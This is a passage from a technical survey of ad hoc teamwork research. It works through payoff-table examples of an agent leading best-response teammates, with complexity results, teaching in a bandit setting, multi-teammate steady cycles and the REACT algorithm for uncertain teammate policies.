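A length of 2 means that the ad hoc agent should always jump. In 44 of the 3 × 3 tables, there was at least one starting cell from which a gradual path lost less payoff than a jump. In 104 others, the agent did not need to lead, because the teammate's best response to every action was already the right one.

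Gradual paths become much more common as tables grow. They were necessary from some starting cell in 928 of the 10 × 10 tables, since more actions mean more chances of an intermediate step that loses little payoff. None of these tables needed a path longer than 5, although 10 is possible. The counts may be a poor guide to real tasks, where payoffs have more structure. If similar actions have similar payoffs, for example, a table may look more like the staircase than like random numbers.

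### What a longer memory changes

A teammate with a longer memory reacts more slowly, which can reverse the choice between jumping and going step by step. With a memory of three, the ad hoc agent in M1 has to play a2 twice before the teammate switches from b0 to b2, so the jump costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual path, the ad hoc agent plays a1 twice to bring the teammate to b1 and then a2 three times to bring it to b2, which costs 15 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 7 = 96. Stone and colleagues print 106 for this path in both versions of the paper because they count the starting step at its payoff of 25 instead of its cost of 15. The jump is still better with the corrected total, but by 1 instead of 11.

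The costs rise unevenly with memory length. With a memory of two, the jump still costs 55, because one a2 in the teammate's two remembered actions is enough to make b2 the best response. The gradual path already costs 89.

A longer memory also means that the team can reach the best cell without being able to stay there. Stone and colleagues show this with a table called M3:

| M3 | b0 | b1 | b2 | Best response |
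|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 0 | 30 | 50 | b2 |
| **a1** | 41 | 20 | 0 | b0 |
| **a2** | 99 | 20 | 100 | b2 |

Suppose the teammate remembers a0, a1 and a2, in that order, and the team is now at (a2, b2). The ad hoc agent plays a2 again and the team earns another 100. a0 then drops out of the teammate's memory, leaving a1, a2 and a2. The best response to these is b0, so the teammate leaves the best cell until a1 drops out too. The team loses only 1 here, but the algorithm still has to allow for such departures, so it accepts a final state only if the teammate will keep playing the same action for as long as the ad hoc agent does.

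The algorithm must also track everything in the teammate's memory. If the ad hoc agent has x actions, there are x^mem possible memories of length mem, so ten actions and a memory of five give 100,000. On a 1 GHz laptop, the 2009 program could find all the best paths within 30 seconds for a 60 × 60 table when the teammate had a memory of one, but only for an 18 × 18 table with a memory of two, 9 × 9 with three, 6 × 6 with four and 4 × 4 with five.

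It would help to know how long an optimal path can be, because the algorithm could then stop early. The staircase table shows that paths of length (min(x, y) − 1) × mem + 1 can be necessary, since the ad hoc agent may have to repeat each action until it fills the teammate's memory. In 2009 Stone and colleagues conjectured that no optimal path is ever longer. By 2013 they knew that this was false, thanks to a counterexample from Leonid Trainer:

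| M5 | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 98 | 0 | 96 | 97.2 | 0 | b0 |
| **a1** | 96 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 96 | 98 | 97.2 | 0 | b2 |
| **a3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 100 | b4 |

With a memory of two, the conjecture allows at most 7 steps from (a0, b0), but the optimal path has 8. The ad hoc agent plays a1 twice, then a2 twice, then goes back to a0 once before it plays a3. Going back to a0 gets the teammate to play b3 with the smallest loss. The best response to a0 alone is b0 and to a2 alone is b2, but b3 does slightly better than either against an equal mixture of a0 and a2. Once the teammate plays b3, the ad hoc agent can switch to a3 and lose only 4 per round instead of 100.

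The original conjecture did not account for mixtures of old actions, which can produce a response that no single action would. Stone and colleagues replaced it with a weaker conjecture, which they left open, that the length is at most (y − 1) × mem + 1. The only upper bound they could prove is min(x, y) × x^(mem−1), which is 16 for M5.

### Is the problem hard for every memory above one?

Stone and colleagues stated in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard for longer memories, and they thanked Michael Littman for helping with a proof. Agmon and Stone published a proof in 2012. NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, would give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones.

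One of these is the Hamiltonian path problem. Given a graph with n nodes, it asks whether there is a route from a given start to a given end that visits every node exactly once. Agmon and Stone convert any such graph into a payoff table as follows:

- Apart from a "start" and a "done" action, each of the ad hoc agent's actions stands for being at a particular node at a particular step. The teammate has similar actions and is inclined to copy the ad hoc agent's last one.
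- A move along an edge of the graph pays 1. A move between two nodes that have no edge between them pays −n⁵. When both agents play "done", they earn n⁴ in every round from then on.
- The teammate also has a "trap" action for each node. If the ad hoc agent has visited the node once, the trap is slightly less attractive than copying. After two visits it is more attractive, and it holds the teammate for so long that the path becomes too expensive.

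The ad hoc agent can reach the end at a cost of at most n(n⁴ − 1) only if the graph has a Hamiltonian path. Any fast algorithm for leading the teammate would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian path problem. For a graph with four nodes, the table is 14 × 21 and the cost limit is 1,020.

The traps work only if the teammate can remember every node on the route, so Agmon and Stone give it a memory of n, which grows with the graph. They state their theorem for any memory of two or more, and call the problem NP-hard even for a memory of exactly two, but the proof does not show this and their own analysis points the other way. For one teammate, their graph of the problem has at most x^(mem+1) × y edges. With a memory of two that is x³y, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can search in polynomial time. The problem is hard when the memory can be arbitrarily long, but only slow for a fixed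 short memory, as the laptop times suggest.

At the other extreme, a teammate might remember the whole game and play the best response to all of it, a rule called fictitious play. Recent research has studied how to compute strategies against this rule and others like it. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) proves a hardness result for learners that base their choices on average past performance, by a reduction from the closely related Hamiltonian cycle problem. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) extends the result to Hedge, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even a nearly optimal strategy against Hedge.

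Both results are for games in which the two players can have different payoffs, so they do not automatically apply to teams, but the difficulty has a similar origin. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), an agent may profit by deliberately passing through states that it would never reach by repeating one strategy. The gradual path in M1 is a small example, since an ad hoc agent that always played a2 would never see its teammate play b1.

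### A teammate that sometimes acts at random

If ε is above zero, the ad hoc agent can no longer be sure which cell it will get. Stone and colleagues replace each payoff with its expected value:

EV(i, j) = (1 − ε) × M(i, j) + ε × (the average of row i)

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. A random action by the teammate may spoil one round, but it does not change what the teammate does later, because the teammate responds only to the ad hoc agent's past actions.

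Randomness can change where the ad hoc agent should lead the team. These are two of the four rows of a table called M4:

| M4 | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a2** | 70 | 98 | 99 | 80 | 86.75 |
| **a3** | 70 | 70 | 98 | 100 | 84.5 |

A teammate that never acts at random answers a3 with b3, for a payoff of 100, and a2 with b2, for 99, so a3 is the better target. If the teammate acts at random with probability ε, a3 is worth 100 − 15.5ε on average and a2 is worth 99 − 12.25ε. When ε is above about 0.31, the ad hoc agent should therefore choose a2, because row a2 loses less when the teammate acts at random. Stone and colleagues report the same change, with (a3, b3) as the target when ε is 0.3 and (a2, b2) when it is 0.4.

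They also report that the optimal path gets shorter as ε rises. With a memory of three, it has 10 steps when ε is 0, 8 when ε is 0.1 and 3 when ε is 0.3. This is plausible, since careful steering is worth less if the teammate often ignores it. If the teammate always acted at random, the ad hoc agent should go straight to the row with the highest average. But the table's row for a1 is probably misprinted. It reads 88, 90, 99 and 80, which would make a1 a better target than a2 at every ε above zero, so the table as printed cannot produce the reported path lengths.

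The ad hoc agent must know both ε and the teammate's memory length to plan the best path. In M1, a wrong guess about memory length adds little to the agent's loss. An agent that jumps because it expects a memory of three loses 55 instead of 52 if the memory is really one. An agent that plays a1 once and then a2 because it expects a memory of one loses 99 instead of 95 if the memory is really three. Agmon and Stone treat uncertainty about the kind of teammate as a separate problem.

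### When to give up the best option in order to teach

In the bandit model of Stone and Kraus, the teammate also follows a known, fixed rule, but the ad hoc agent changes the teammate's beliefs about the world rather than its expectations of what the agent will do. In the beach example from the previous section, the new robot can either go to the best beach or bring back cans from the better of the old robot's two beaches, to raise the old robot's average for that beach.

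Let μ*, μ₁ and μ₂ be the true averages of the best, middle and worst beaches. The old robot has seen n₁ results from the middle beach with an average of x̄₁, and its average for the worst beach, x̄₂, is higher. To change the old robot's mind, the new robot has to bring back more than

y = x̄₂(n₁ + 1) − x̄₁n₁

from the middle beach. With one round left, it should teach if

P(result > y) × (μ₁ − μ₂) > μ* − μ₁

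where the left side is the expected gain from teaching and the right side is what the new robot gives up. These formulas give the threshold of 8 cans and the minimum chance of one quarter in the earlier example.

The rule against teaching the old robot about a beach it is about to visit anyway has a short proof. Suppose the new robot goes to the middle beach when the old robot was about to go there itself. The old robot sees the result and then chooses a beach. If the new robot instead spends two rounds at the best beach, the old robot goes to the middle beach in the first round, sees the same kind of result, and makes the same choice in the second. The new robot can then continue as it would have after teaching, one round behind. It has gained two trips to the best beach, worth 2μ*, and lost one final round, worth at most μ* + μ₁. The same reasoning rules out teaching while the old robot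 still has an untried beach, because it will try that beach without help.

The best decision can switch back and forth as the number of rounds left increases. In one example from Stone and colleagues, each trip either succeeds or fails, and the chance of success is 0.5 at the best beach, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.16 at the worst. The old robot has seen one success in three trips to the middle beach and two in five to the worst. With one round left, teaching is worse than not teaching, because it gives up 0.1 expected successes and gains only 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. With two rounds left, teaching is better, with 1.354 expected successes compared with 1.32. It is worse again with three or four rounds left, and better with five to sixteen.

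The result for two rounds depends on how the old robot breaks ties. If it gets no help and then fails at the worst beach, as is likely, its two averages tie at one third. The algorithm assumes that the robot then returns to the worst beach. If the robot tossed a coin instead, not teaching would be better, by 1.42 to 1.38.

Whether to teach depends on the amount of evidence as well as the average. With four rounds left, the new robot should teach if the old robot has seen two successes in six trips to the middle beach, but not if it has seen one success in three trips. One likely reason is that a failed demonstration does more harm when there is less evidence, since it lowers the average from 1/3 to 1/4 after three trips but only to 2/7 after six.

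Teaching is seldom the right choice. In one run of the algorithm with the same three beaches and 15 rounds to go, not teaching was best in 80,300 of the 81,600 situations it considered. This might suggest "never teach" as a rule of thumb for normally distributed payoffs, where there is no efficient exact method beyond the last round. Stone and Kraus compared it with two other rules: to teach whenever the old robot prefers the worse beach, and to teach whenever doing so would be worthwhile if this were the last round. Each of the three did best under some conditions. The experiment was small, with five random draws for each of six kinds of starting situation and ten trials per test, so it doesn't show which rule is best overall.

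If the old robot can choose among more than two beaches, the new robot may have reason to draw attention to one that is not the best of them. Suppose the old robot's three beaches succeed with probability 0.1, 0.095 and 0.0001, and the new robot's own beach with probability 0.101. By extraordinary luck, the old robot has seen 7 successes in 24 trips to the third beach. It has seen one in three at the first beach, so it will go there next and probably fail. That failure would lower the first beach's average to 1/4, and the old robot would then move to the third. With two rounds left, the new robot does best to visit the second beach, where the old robot has seen one success in four trips. A success there would raise that beach's average to 2/5 and keep the old robot away from the third. The gain is small (0.3215 against 0.3202), and Stone and colleagues concede that such a situation is unlikely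 to arise.

All these results assume that the new robot knows how many rounds remain. Barrett and Stone (2011), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits*, removed this assumption by letting the game go on forever with discounted payoffs. The new robot should still never visit the worst beach, copy what the old robot is about to do, or teach while the old robot has a beach left to try.

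Barrett and Stone also prove that teaching can still be worthwhile, but their example requires a discount factor of 0.1 or less, meaning tomorrow's cans count for at most a tenth of today's. They need such heavy discounting because they compare the worst case after teaching with the best case without it. Teaching may well be worthwhile at higher discount factors too, since these give more weight to the future benefits of a lasting lesson.

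## What changes when there are several teammates?

With one best-response teammate, the ad hoc agent can always bring the team to the highest payoff in the table by playing its half of the best joint action, because the teammate will respond with the other half. Agmon and Stone showed in 2012 that this is not guaranteed with two teammates. Each teammate responds to the other as well as to the ad hoc agent, so the two can keep each other from switching to the best joint action.

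Their basic model has an ad hoc agent A and two teammates, B and C, with a common payoff. All three choose at the same time. B plays the best response to what A and C did in the last round, and C plays the best response to what A and B did. After the joint action (a, b, c), the next one is therefore

(a′, BR_B(a, c), BR_C(a, b))

where BR_B and BR_C are the best responses of B and C, and a′ is any action that A likes. A's choice affects the payoff at once but affects its teammates only a round later.

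### An optimum out of reach

In Agmon and Stone's first example, each agent has two actions:

| | a0, c0 | a0, c1 | a1, c0 | a1, c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| **b1** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The team starts at (a0, b0, c0), which is worth 5, and the maximum is 20 at (a1, b1, c1). B expects C to repeat c0. Against c0, b0 earns 5 instead of 1 if A plays a0, and 8 instead of 4 if A plays a1, so B stays at b0. C expects B to repeat b0. Against b0, c0 earns 5 instead of 2 if A plays a0, and 8 instead of 6 if A plays a1, so C stays at c0. The best A can do is play a1 in every round, for a payoff of 8. The team would gain another 12 per round if B and C then switched together, but each of them considers only its own move.

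(b0, c0) is a Nash equilibrium between B and C whatever A does. So is (b1, c1), and a team that started there could earn 20. If the team started at (b0, c1), B would switch to b1 to match c1 while C switched to c0 to match b0. They would both switch back in the next round and keep switching forever. With A at a1, the payoffs would alternate between 4 and 6. The long-run average is 5, 8 or 20 depending on where the team starts, and A cannot influence which, because B and C respond the same way to a0 and a1.

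*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) describes the same endless swapping between two players with a common interest. Its remedy is inertia, where a player sometimes keeps its current policy even when another would be better. If only one of B and C switched, they would reach an equilibrium, though it could be the one worth 8.

The second example changes four of the eight payoffs, and the optimum comes within reach:

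| | a0, c0 | a0, c1 | a1, c0 | a1, c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 5 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| **b1** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

C now gains by moving alone to c1, which earns 10 against a0 and b0. A switches to a1 in the same round, so the team earns 14. B then sees a1 and c1 and moves to b1, and the team earns 20. Measured as before, the team falls short of the maximum by 15 in the starting round, 6 in the next and 0 from then on, a total of 21. A still has to lead. If A stayed at a0, b1 would earn only 2 against c1, so B would not move and the team would settle at 10.

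### Steady cycles

The best joint action may be out of reach, so the ad hoc agent needs another target. This can't always be a single joint action, because the teammates may never settle on one. Agmon and Stone instead use a steady cycle, a sequence of joint actions that the team can repeat forever. Each joint action must be able to follow the one before it, and the first must be able to follow the last. The optimal steady cycle is the reachable one with the lowest average cost.

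In the first example, this cycle is the single joint action (a1, b0, c0), at a cost of 12 per round. Whenever the highest payoff in the table is reachable, the optimal cycle is the joint action that earns it, because no teammate can gain by deviating from it.

Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, give a four-agent game in which the team can get stuck in a longer cycle. Two teammates alternate between (c2, d2), worth 1, and (c3, d3), worth 6, for an average of 3.5. Both (c2, d3) and (c3, d2) would be worth 10, but each teammate chooses the best response to the other's last action, so both switch at once and the cycle continues.

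### Finding the best cycle and the way to it

Agmon and Stone turn the game into a directed graph. Every joint action is a vertex, and an edge runs from one joint action to another if the second can follow the first. The weight of the edge is the cost of the joint action it leads to. If A, B and C have x, y and z actions, there are xyz vertices. Each has x outgoing edges, one for each action that A could take next, so there are x²yz edges. The algorithm then has three steps:

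1. Search outwards from the starting joint action and discard every vertex that the team cannot reach.
2. Find the cycle with the lowest mean cost in what remains. A standard algorithm from 1978 does this in time proportional to the number of vertices times the number of edges, or O(x³y²z²).
3. Find the cheapest path from the start to any vertex on that cycle with Dijkstra's algorithm. Agmon and Stone allow one run for each of the t vertices on the cycle, which takes O(tx²yz log(xyz)), but a single run gives the distances to all of them.

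The last step minimises the right quantity only if the cycle has zero cost. Suppose the best reachable cycle costs 12 per round, and the team can either enter it at once or first spend a round on a joint action that costs 5. The algorithm does not choose the detour because it adds 5 to the cost of the path, even though it would save the team 7 overall by replacing a round that costs 12. Subtracting the cycle's mean cost from every edge would correct this, as long as all paths are compared at the same end point on the cycle. Some edges would then have negative weights, which Dijkstra's algorithm cannot handle but other shortest-path methods can.

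The same construction works for N agents. Agmon and Stone describe the algorithm as polynomial, which is true relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table has one entry for every joint action, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has r actions, the graph has r^N vertices and r^(N+1) edges, and finding the best cycle takes about r^(2N+1) steps. With four actions each, three agents have 64 joint actions, ten have about a million and twenty have about a trillion. For ten agents, finding the best cycle takes about 4 trillion steps.

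*Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) gives a faster method for that step, a randomised algorithm that finds the cycle with the lowest mean cost in time almost proportional to the size of the graph. This saves a lot of time with ten agents, but with twenty the program would still have to go through trillions of edges.

### A longer memory can help or hurt

With a longer memory, B responds to the recent frequencies of both A's and C's actions, which it multiplies as if the two had chosen independently. Agmon and Stone had hoped that the reachable part of the graph would change in a predictable way as memory grew, which would have limited the search. They found examples in both directions. In this one, a longer memory makes the optimum reachable:

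| | a0, c0 | a0, c1 | a1, c0 | a1, c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 8 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| **b1** | 3 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

The team again starts at (a0, b0, c0). If B and C remember only the previous round and A plays a1 from the second round on, B and C alternate between (b0, c1) and (b1, c0). After (b0, c1), B moves to b1 because it saw c1, but at the same time C returns to c0 because it saw b0. No other sequence of A's actions brings them to (b1, c1) either, so A does best to stay at a0, where the team earns 18.

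With a memory of two, persisting with a1 succeeds. After the starting round, the team earns 4, 4 and 6, and then 20 in every later round. The 6 comes from (b1, c0), where teammates with the shorter memory would have swapped. B remembers one c1, so b1 is worth 13 on average and b0 is worth 7. C remembers one b1, so c1 is worth 12 and c0 is worth 8. B therefore chooses b1 and C chooses c1, which gives the optimum. Compared with earning 20 every round, the three poor rounds fall short by 46 in total, while staying at 18 falls short by 2 per round. Leading is therefore worthwhile only if more than 23 rounds remain after the start.

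The opposite case has three actions for each teammate. These are the payoffs when A plays a1:

| | c0 | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| **b1** | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| **b2** | 3 | 13 | 14 |

Playing a0 instead of a1 lowers every payoff by 1, so A's choice doesn't affect how the teammates respond. Teammates with a memory of one go from (b0, c0) to (b1, c1) and then to (b2, c2), where they stay. With a memory of two, they get only as far as (b1, c1). Each then remembers one old action and one new one, and the best responses to that mixture are b0 and c0, although c2 is only half a point behind c0. The teammates return to (b0, c0) for two rounds and then try (b1, c1) again. If A always plays a1, the payoffs in this cycle are 7, 11 and 11, an average of about 9.7 instead of 14.

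Longer memories also enlarge the graph, because each vertex must record everything the teammates remember. Agmon and Stone give an upper bound of x^mem × yz vertices for a memory of length mem. This appears too low, since it allows only x possible successors for each remembered joint action, whereas the teammates' responses also depend on earlier rounds. In the example where memory helps, their formula gives 16 vertices for a memory of two, but the team can reach 17. A safe upper bound is (xyz)^mem, which is 64 here.

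### How often is the optimum out of reach?

In their 2014 experiments, Agmon and colleagues generated 10 million random payoff tables with four to six agents and two to four actions per agent. In most cases the ad hoc agent could lead its teammates to nearly every cell, and this became easier with more agents or more actions.

A calculation for three agents shows why. If all payoffs are independent random numbers, the two teammates stay at (b0, c0) under a given action of A only if it pays more than every cell that one of them could reach alone. With two actions each, there are two such cells, so the chance is 1/3 for each of A's actions and 1/9 for both. With three actions each, there are four such cells, so the chance is 1/5 for each of A's actions and 1/125 for all three.

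Random tables probably make the problem look rarer than it is. In many real tasks, agents do well when they match each other, for example by using the same radio channel. An agent that changes channel alone loses contact with the rest, so a team can get stuck on a poor channel even if everyone would prefer another. Agmon and colleagues also warn that the rates they found may not hold for the tables that agents face in practice.

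### Leading with several agents

The designer might send several coordinated ad hoc agents instead of one. The graph keeps the same vertices, but each vertex has an outgoing edge for every combination of the ad hoc agents' actions. In a team of four agents with two actions each, a vertex has two edges with one ad hoc agent, four with two and eight with three.

If only one best-response teammate is left, the leaders act like a single agent with many actions, so the maximum is always reachable, as in the two-agent case. With at least two best-response teammates, the maximum may be unreachable however many leaders there are. To prove this, Agmon and Stone give the two teammates a copy of the payoffs from the first example for every combination of the leaders' actions. The two teammates then never leave (b0, c0), even in a team of 100 with 98 leaders.

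It also matters which agents the designer controls. The first example gives these results if the remaining agents all play best responses:

| Designer controls | Best lasting payoff | Total cost of reaching 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – |
| B | 20 | 31 |
| C | 20 | 29 |
| A and B | 20 | 31 |
| A and C | 20 | 29 |
| B and C | 20 | 15 |

B and C can each lead the team to 20 alone, but A cannot. B does so by playing b1 and accepting a payoff of 4 for one round, because A moves to a1 without help and C then follows. Adding A as a second leader alongside B or C gains nothing.

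Research on network games studies this choice directly. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (2020) looks for the smallest set of players a planner must control for the others to reach the desired outcome through best responses. Players can have different payoffs, but each has two actions and gains more from switching to the desired one as others switch. *Controlling network coordination games* (2019) shows that, when players update one at a time, controlling a set of players is enough only if the others can switch in some order without anyone having to switch back.

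In other settings each extra leader adds some influence. *Ad Hoc Teamwork for Leading a Flock* (Genter, Agmon and Stone, 2013) models birds that turn to the average direction of all the birds they can see, including themselves. If k leaders are visible to m flocking birds that share one position and direction, they can turn the flock by just under k/(m + k) × 180° in one step. One leader can turn two birds by almost 60°, and four leaders can turn them by almost 120°. The leaders gain nothing by facing different ways. Averaging makes the birds turn part of the way towards the direction of any leader they can see, whereas B and C in the first example ignore A. Stationary leaders may still lose their influence if they drop out of view as the birds turn.

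### What the model keeps from the two-agent case

Agmon and Stone's basic model allows several teammates but keeps most of the other assumptions. Every agent knows the payoff table and sees what all the others do. The world still has no state apart from the history of play. The ad hoc agent also knows its teammates' response rules, which never change.

Agmon and Stone note that their results also apply to teammates whose rules are not best responses, as long as they decide from a fixed number of past rounds. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) examines reachability for learners that gradually shift probability towards actions that have done well, specifically whether an ordinary player can bring them to any mixture of actions through its own strategy alone, without changing their payoffs. When the teammate's rule is unknown, the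 ad hoc agent has to learn it. Mirsky and colleagues cite research by Xie and colleagues that uses deep learning to model both a teammate's strategy and how it changes between interactions.

The teammates must also respond without error. A random action by the teammate affects only one round in the two-agent model, but with several teammates it can affect later rounds because the others respond to it. If B plays b1 once by accident in the first example, C moves to c1 as B returns to b0, and the two keep switching in this way. The average payoff falls from 8 to 5 until one of them makes another mistake, which may return it to 8 or raise it to 20. The ad hoc agent would then have to include the probabilities of such mistakes in its planning, so it would be solving a Markov decision process instead of searching for a cycle.

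## What if a teammate follows one of several known policies?

In 2014, Agmon and colleagues gave the ad hoc agent a list of possible policies for one of its teammates, with a probability for each. The agent still knows the payoff table and sees every action. In the simplest case, the teammate is either a best-response agent or a second ad hoc agent from another designer, which is also trying to lead. The ad hoc agent and this teammate cannot tell each other what they are.

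A second leader should make the task easier if the two ad hoc agents recognise each other, because they can then go straight to the best joint action. But each has to guess what kind of agent the other is and what the other is guessing about it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Agmon and Stone had already studied this problem for two agents in 2012, with the following table:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
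|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a1** | 0 | 16 | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| **a2** | 0 | 0 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| **a3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| **a4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The game starts at (a0, b0). Suppose A, the ad hoc agent, knows that B is a best-response agent. B answers a0 with b1, a1 with b2, a2 with b3, and both a3 and a4 with b4. A's lowest-cost sequence is (a1, b1), (a2, b2), (a3, b3) and then (a4, b4), with a total cost of 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 after the starting round.

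Now suppose B is an ad hoc agent that wrongly assumes that A is a best-response agent. B expects A to stay at a0, the best response to b0, so it starts to lead by playing b1. If A knows this, it plays a1 for a payoff of 16. Because a1 was not the best response to b0, B realises that A is an ad hoc agent too. Both then move to the best cell, and the total cost is only 6.

The next level is a B that assumes A is treating it as a best-response agent. This B expects a1, the first step of the 12-point route, and plays b2. If A predicts this, it plays a2 and the cost falls to 4. The cost is still 4 at the fourth level, then 2 at the fifth and sixth, and 0 from the seventh onwards, where both agents go straight to (a4, b4).

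Agmon and colleagues show that each level of belief adds only one new hypothesis, although with two kinds of agent at every level the number of possible chains of belief would double each time. Most of these chains make no difference. A best-response agent has no theory about its partner, so a chain ends when it reaches one. If every agent in the chain is an ad hoc agent, both agents go straight to the best cell, however long the chain is.

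They also prove that the useful depth is at most linear in the number of actions. Going two levels deeper lets each agent improve its first move once, given what it expects from the other. The payoff of that first joint action never falls, and whenever it rises, A has switched to an action it did not choose at earlier levels. A eventually runs out of new actions, so the improvement has to stop. In their example, where each agent has four actions, it stops at the fourth level.

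This shortens the list of hypotheses, but A still has to choose one to act on. Agmon and Stone considered the first three kinds of teammate. These are the total costs in the table above:

| A assumes that B is | B is a best-response agent | B is ad hoc and expects an ad hoc partner | B is ad hoc and expects a best-response partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A best-response agent** | 12 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
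| **Ad hoc, expecting an ad hoc partner** | 22 | 0 | 22 | 14.7 |
| **Ad hoc, expecting a best-response partner** | 28 | 17 | 6 | 17 |

(Agmon and Stone give 18.6 for the last average, but the payoffs in their table add up to 17. The ranking is the same.)

If all three are equally likely, A should act as if B were a best-response agent, though the margin is small. A should switch to the second assumption once its probability exceeds about 0.36, if the other two remain equally likely.

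### Points of no return

With two agents, a wrong guess loses the team a limited amount of payoff, because the team still reaches the best cell eventually. Agmon and colleagues prove a similar result for three agents, when one teammate is a best-response agent and A wrongly assumes that the other, actually an ad hoc agent, is one too. Once the two ad hoc agents recognise each other, they only have to lead the best-response agent, and they can always bring it to the best cell.

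A team of four can have two followers, and then a wrong guess can be permanent. In the four-agent game from the previous section, C and D are best-response agents and B is unknown. The start, (a0, b0, c0, d0), is worth 1 and the maximum is 20. C and D will move to c1 and d1 in the next round whatever A and B do. What happens after that depends on whether A and B match:

| Long-run payoff | B is ad hoc and stays at b0 | B is a best-response agent and moves to b1 |
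|---|---|---|
| **A stays at a0** | 20 | 3.5 |
| **A moves to a1** | 3.5 | 20 |

If A and B play a0 and b0, for example, C sees that c4 would earn 20 and moves there, while D has no reason to leave d1. If A and B play a0 and b1, C and D can each get 9 instead of 8 by moving alone, so both move and end up at (c2, d2). This starts the cycle described earlier, which A and B cannot stop.

Agmon and colleagues call the starting position a point of no return, because A's choice there decides which steady cycles the team can still reach. A must choose before learning which policy B follows, since B's first informative move comes in the same round.

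If B is an ad hoc agent with probability 0.8, staying at a0 has an expected long-run payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7. Moving to a1 has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 6.8, so A should stay.

A cautious designer who planned for the weakest possible teammate might have chosen a1. This common way to guarantee a minimum result depends on a better teammate only ever helping, which isn't true here. A second ad hoc agent acts differently from a best-response agent in the first round, and its action conflicts with a plan made for the weaker teammate.

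### How REACT chooses

Agmon and colleagues turned this calculation into an algorithm called REACT (Reducing Expected Action Costs for Teamwork). It works on the graph of joint actions from the previous section:

1. For each policy on the list, find the best reachable steady cycle and the cheapest path to it.
2. At every joint action, record the long-run payoff and the remaining cost under each policy.
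3. Find the joint actions where the best paths for different policies separate.
4. At each of these, calculate the expected long-run payoff of every possible next step, weighting the policies by their probabilities, and take the step with the highest.
5. If several steps tie, take the one with the lowest expected cost of getting to the cycle.

The long-run payoff comes first because the game never ends. A team in the wrong cycle loses something in every round, whereas a bad route to the right cycle causes a single fixed loss. This priority can be a mistake in a game of limited length. REACT would accept a detour that loses 50 to reach a cycle that yields 0.01 more per round, and the team would need 5,000 rounds to make up the loss. The strategy maximises an expected value, so it will accept a small chance of a permanent loss if the odds are good enough, although Agmon and colleagues describe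 it as risk-averse.

When one teammate's policy is uncertain, REACT runs in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. When several teammates' policies are uncertain, it needs a graph for every combination of policies, so three teammates with four possible policies each require 64 graphs.

### Ten million random tables

To see whether points of no return occur outside hand-made examples, Agmon and colleagues generated 10 million random payoff tables, with payoffs between 0 and 1, for four agents with three actions each. Two teammates were known to be best-response agents, and the third followed one of four equally likely policies. Two of these policies are described above. The other two were a restricted best response, which never uses one of its three actions, and a second-best response, which might represent a teammate with a slightly different agenda.

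The table below gives the number of games in which the team missed the best cycle it could have reached if the ad hoc agent had known the policy. The last row is the average of the four above it:

| True policy | Assumes ad hoc | Assumes best response | Assumes restricted | Assumes second-best | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ad hoc** | 0 | 88 | 142 | 461 | 88 |
| **Best response** | 27,618 | 0 | 32,730 | 39,097 | 9,709 |
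| **Restricted** | 54,072 | 58,990 | 0 | 73,932 | 16,829 |
| **Second-best** | 4,861 | 4,408 | 5,065 | 0 | 3,059 |
| **Average** | 21,638 | 15,872 | 9,484 | 28,373 | 7,421 |

When the teammate was a best-response agent, REACT missed the best cycle about a third as often as an agent that mistook the teammate for an ad hoc agent. REACT had no such advantage when the teammate was an ad hoc agent: it and an agent that assumed a best-response teammate each failed 88 times. Failures were rare in this case because a second ad hoc agent can help the team recover from a mistake.

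Agmon and colleagues compare REACT with wrong assumptions about the teammate's policy. A designer who doesn't know the policy would want to compare REACT with the best fixed assumption, which will sometimes be right. REACT's advantage over that baseline is smaller. Always assuming the restricted policy leads to 9,484 failures on average, and REACT reduces this by 22%. It reduces the payoff lost per round by only about 11%.

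Even the worst assumption failed in fewer than 1% of games, but this rate may not hold in real tasks, because cells are seldom out of reach in random tables. Agmon and colleagues also prove that points of no return can exist in tables of any size, and that the loss can be as large as the payoffs allow. In any table that has such a point, the payoffs can be changed so that the best cycle has a payoff of 1 and everything else is almost 0. A wrong guess then loses nearly the whole payoff in every round.

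### Learning what the teammate pays attention to

REACT assumes the true policy is on the list. Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Cooperating with a Markovian Ad Hoc Teammate*, replaced the list of policies with a list of features, which are facts about the history of play, such as the joint action two rounds ago. The teammate may follow any policy that depends only on some of these features. The next value of each feature must follow from the features' current values and the latest joint action.

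They call such a teammate Markovian. Teammates with limited memory qualify, and so do some whose actions depend on the whole history. For example, one yes-or-no feature is enough to describe a teammate that plays heads whenever its partner has played heads an even number of times since the game began.

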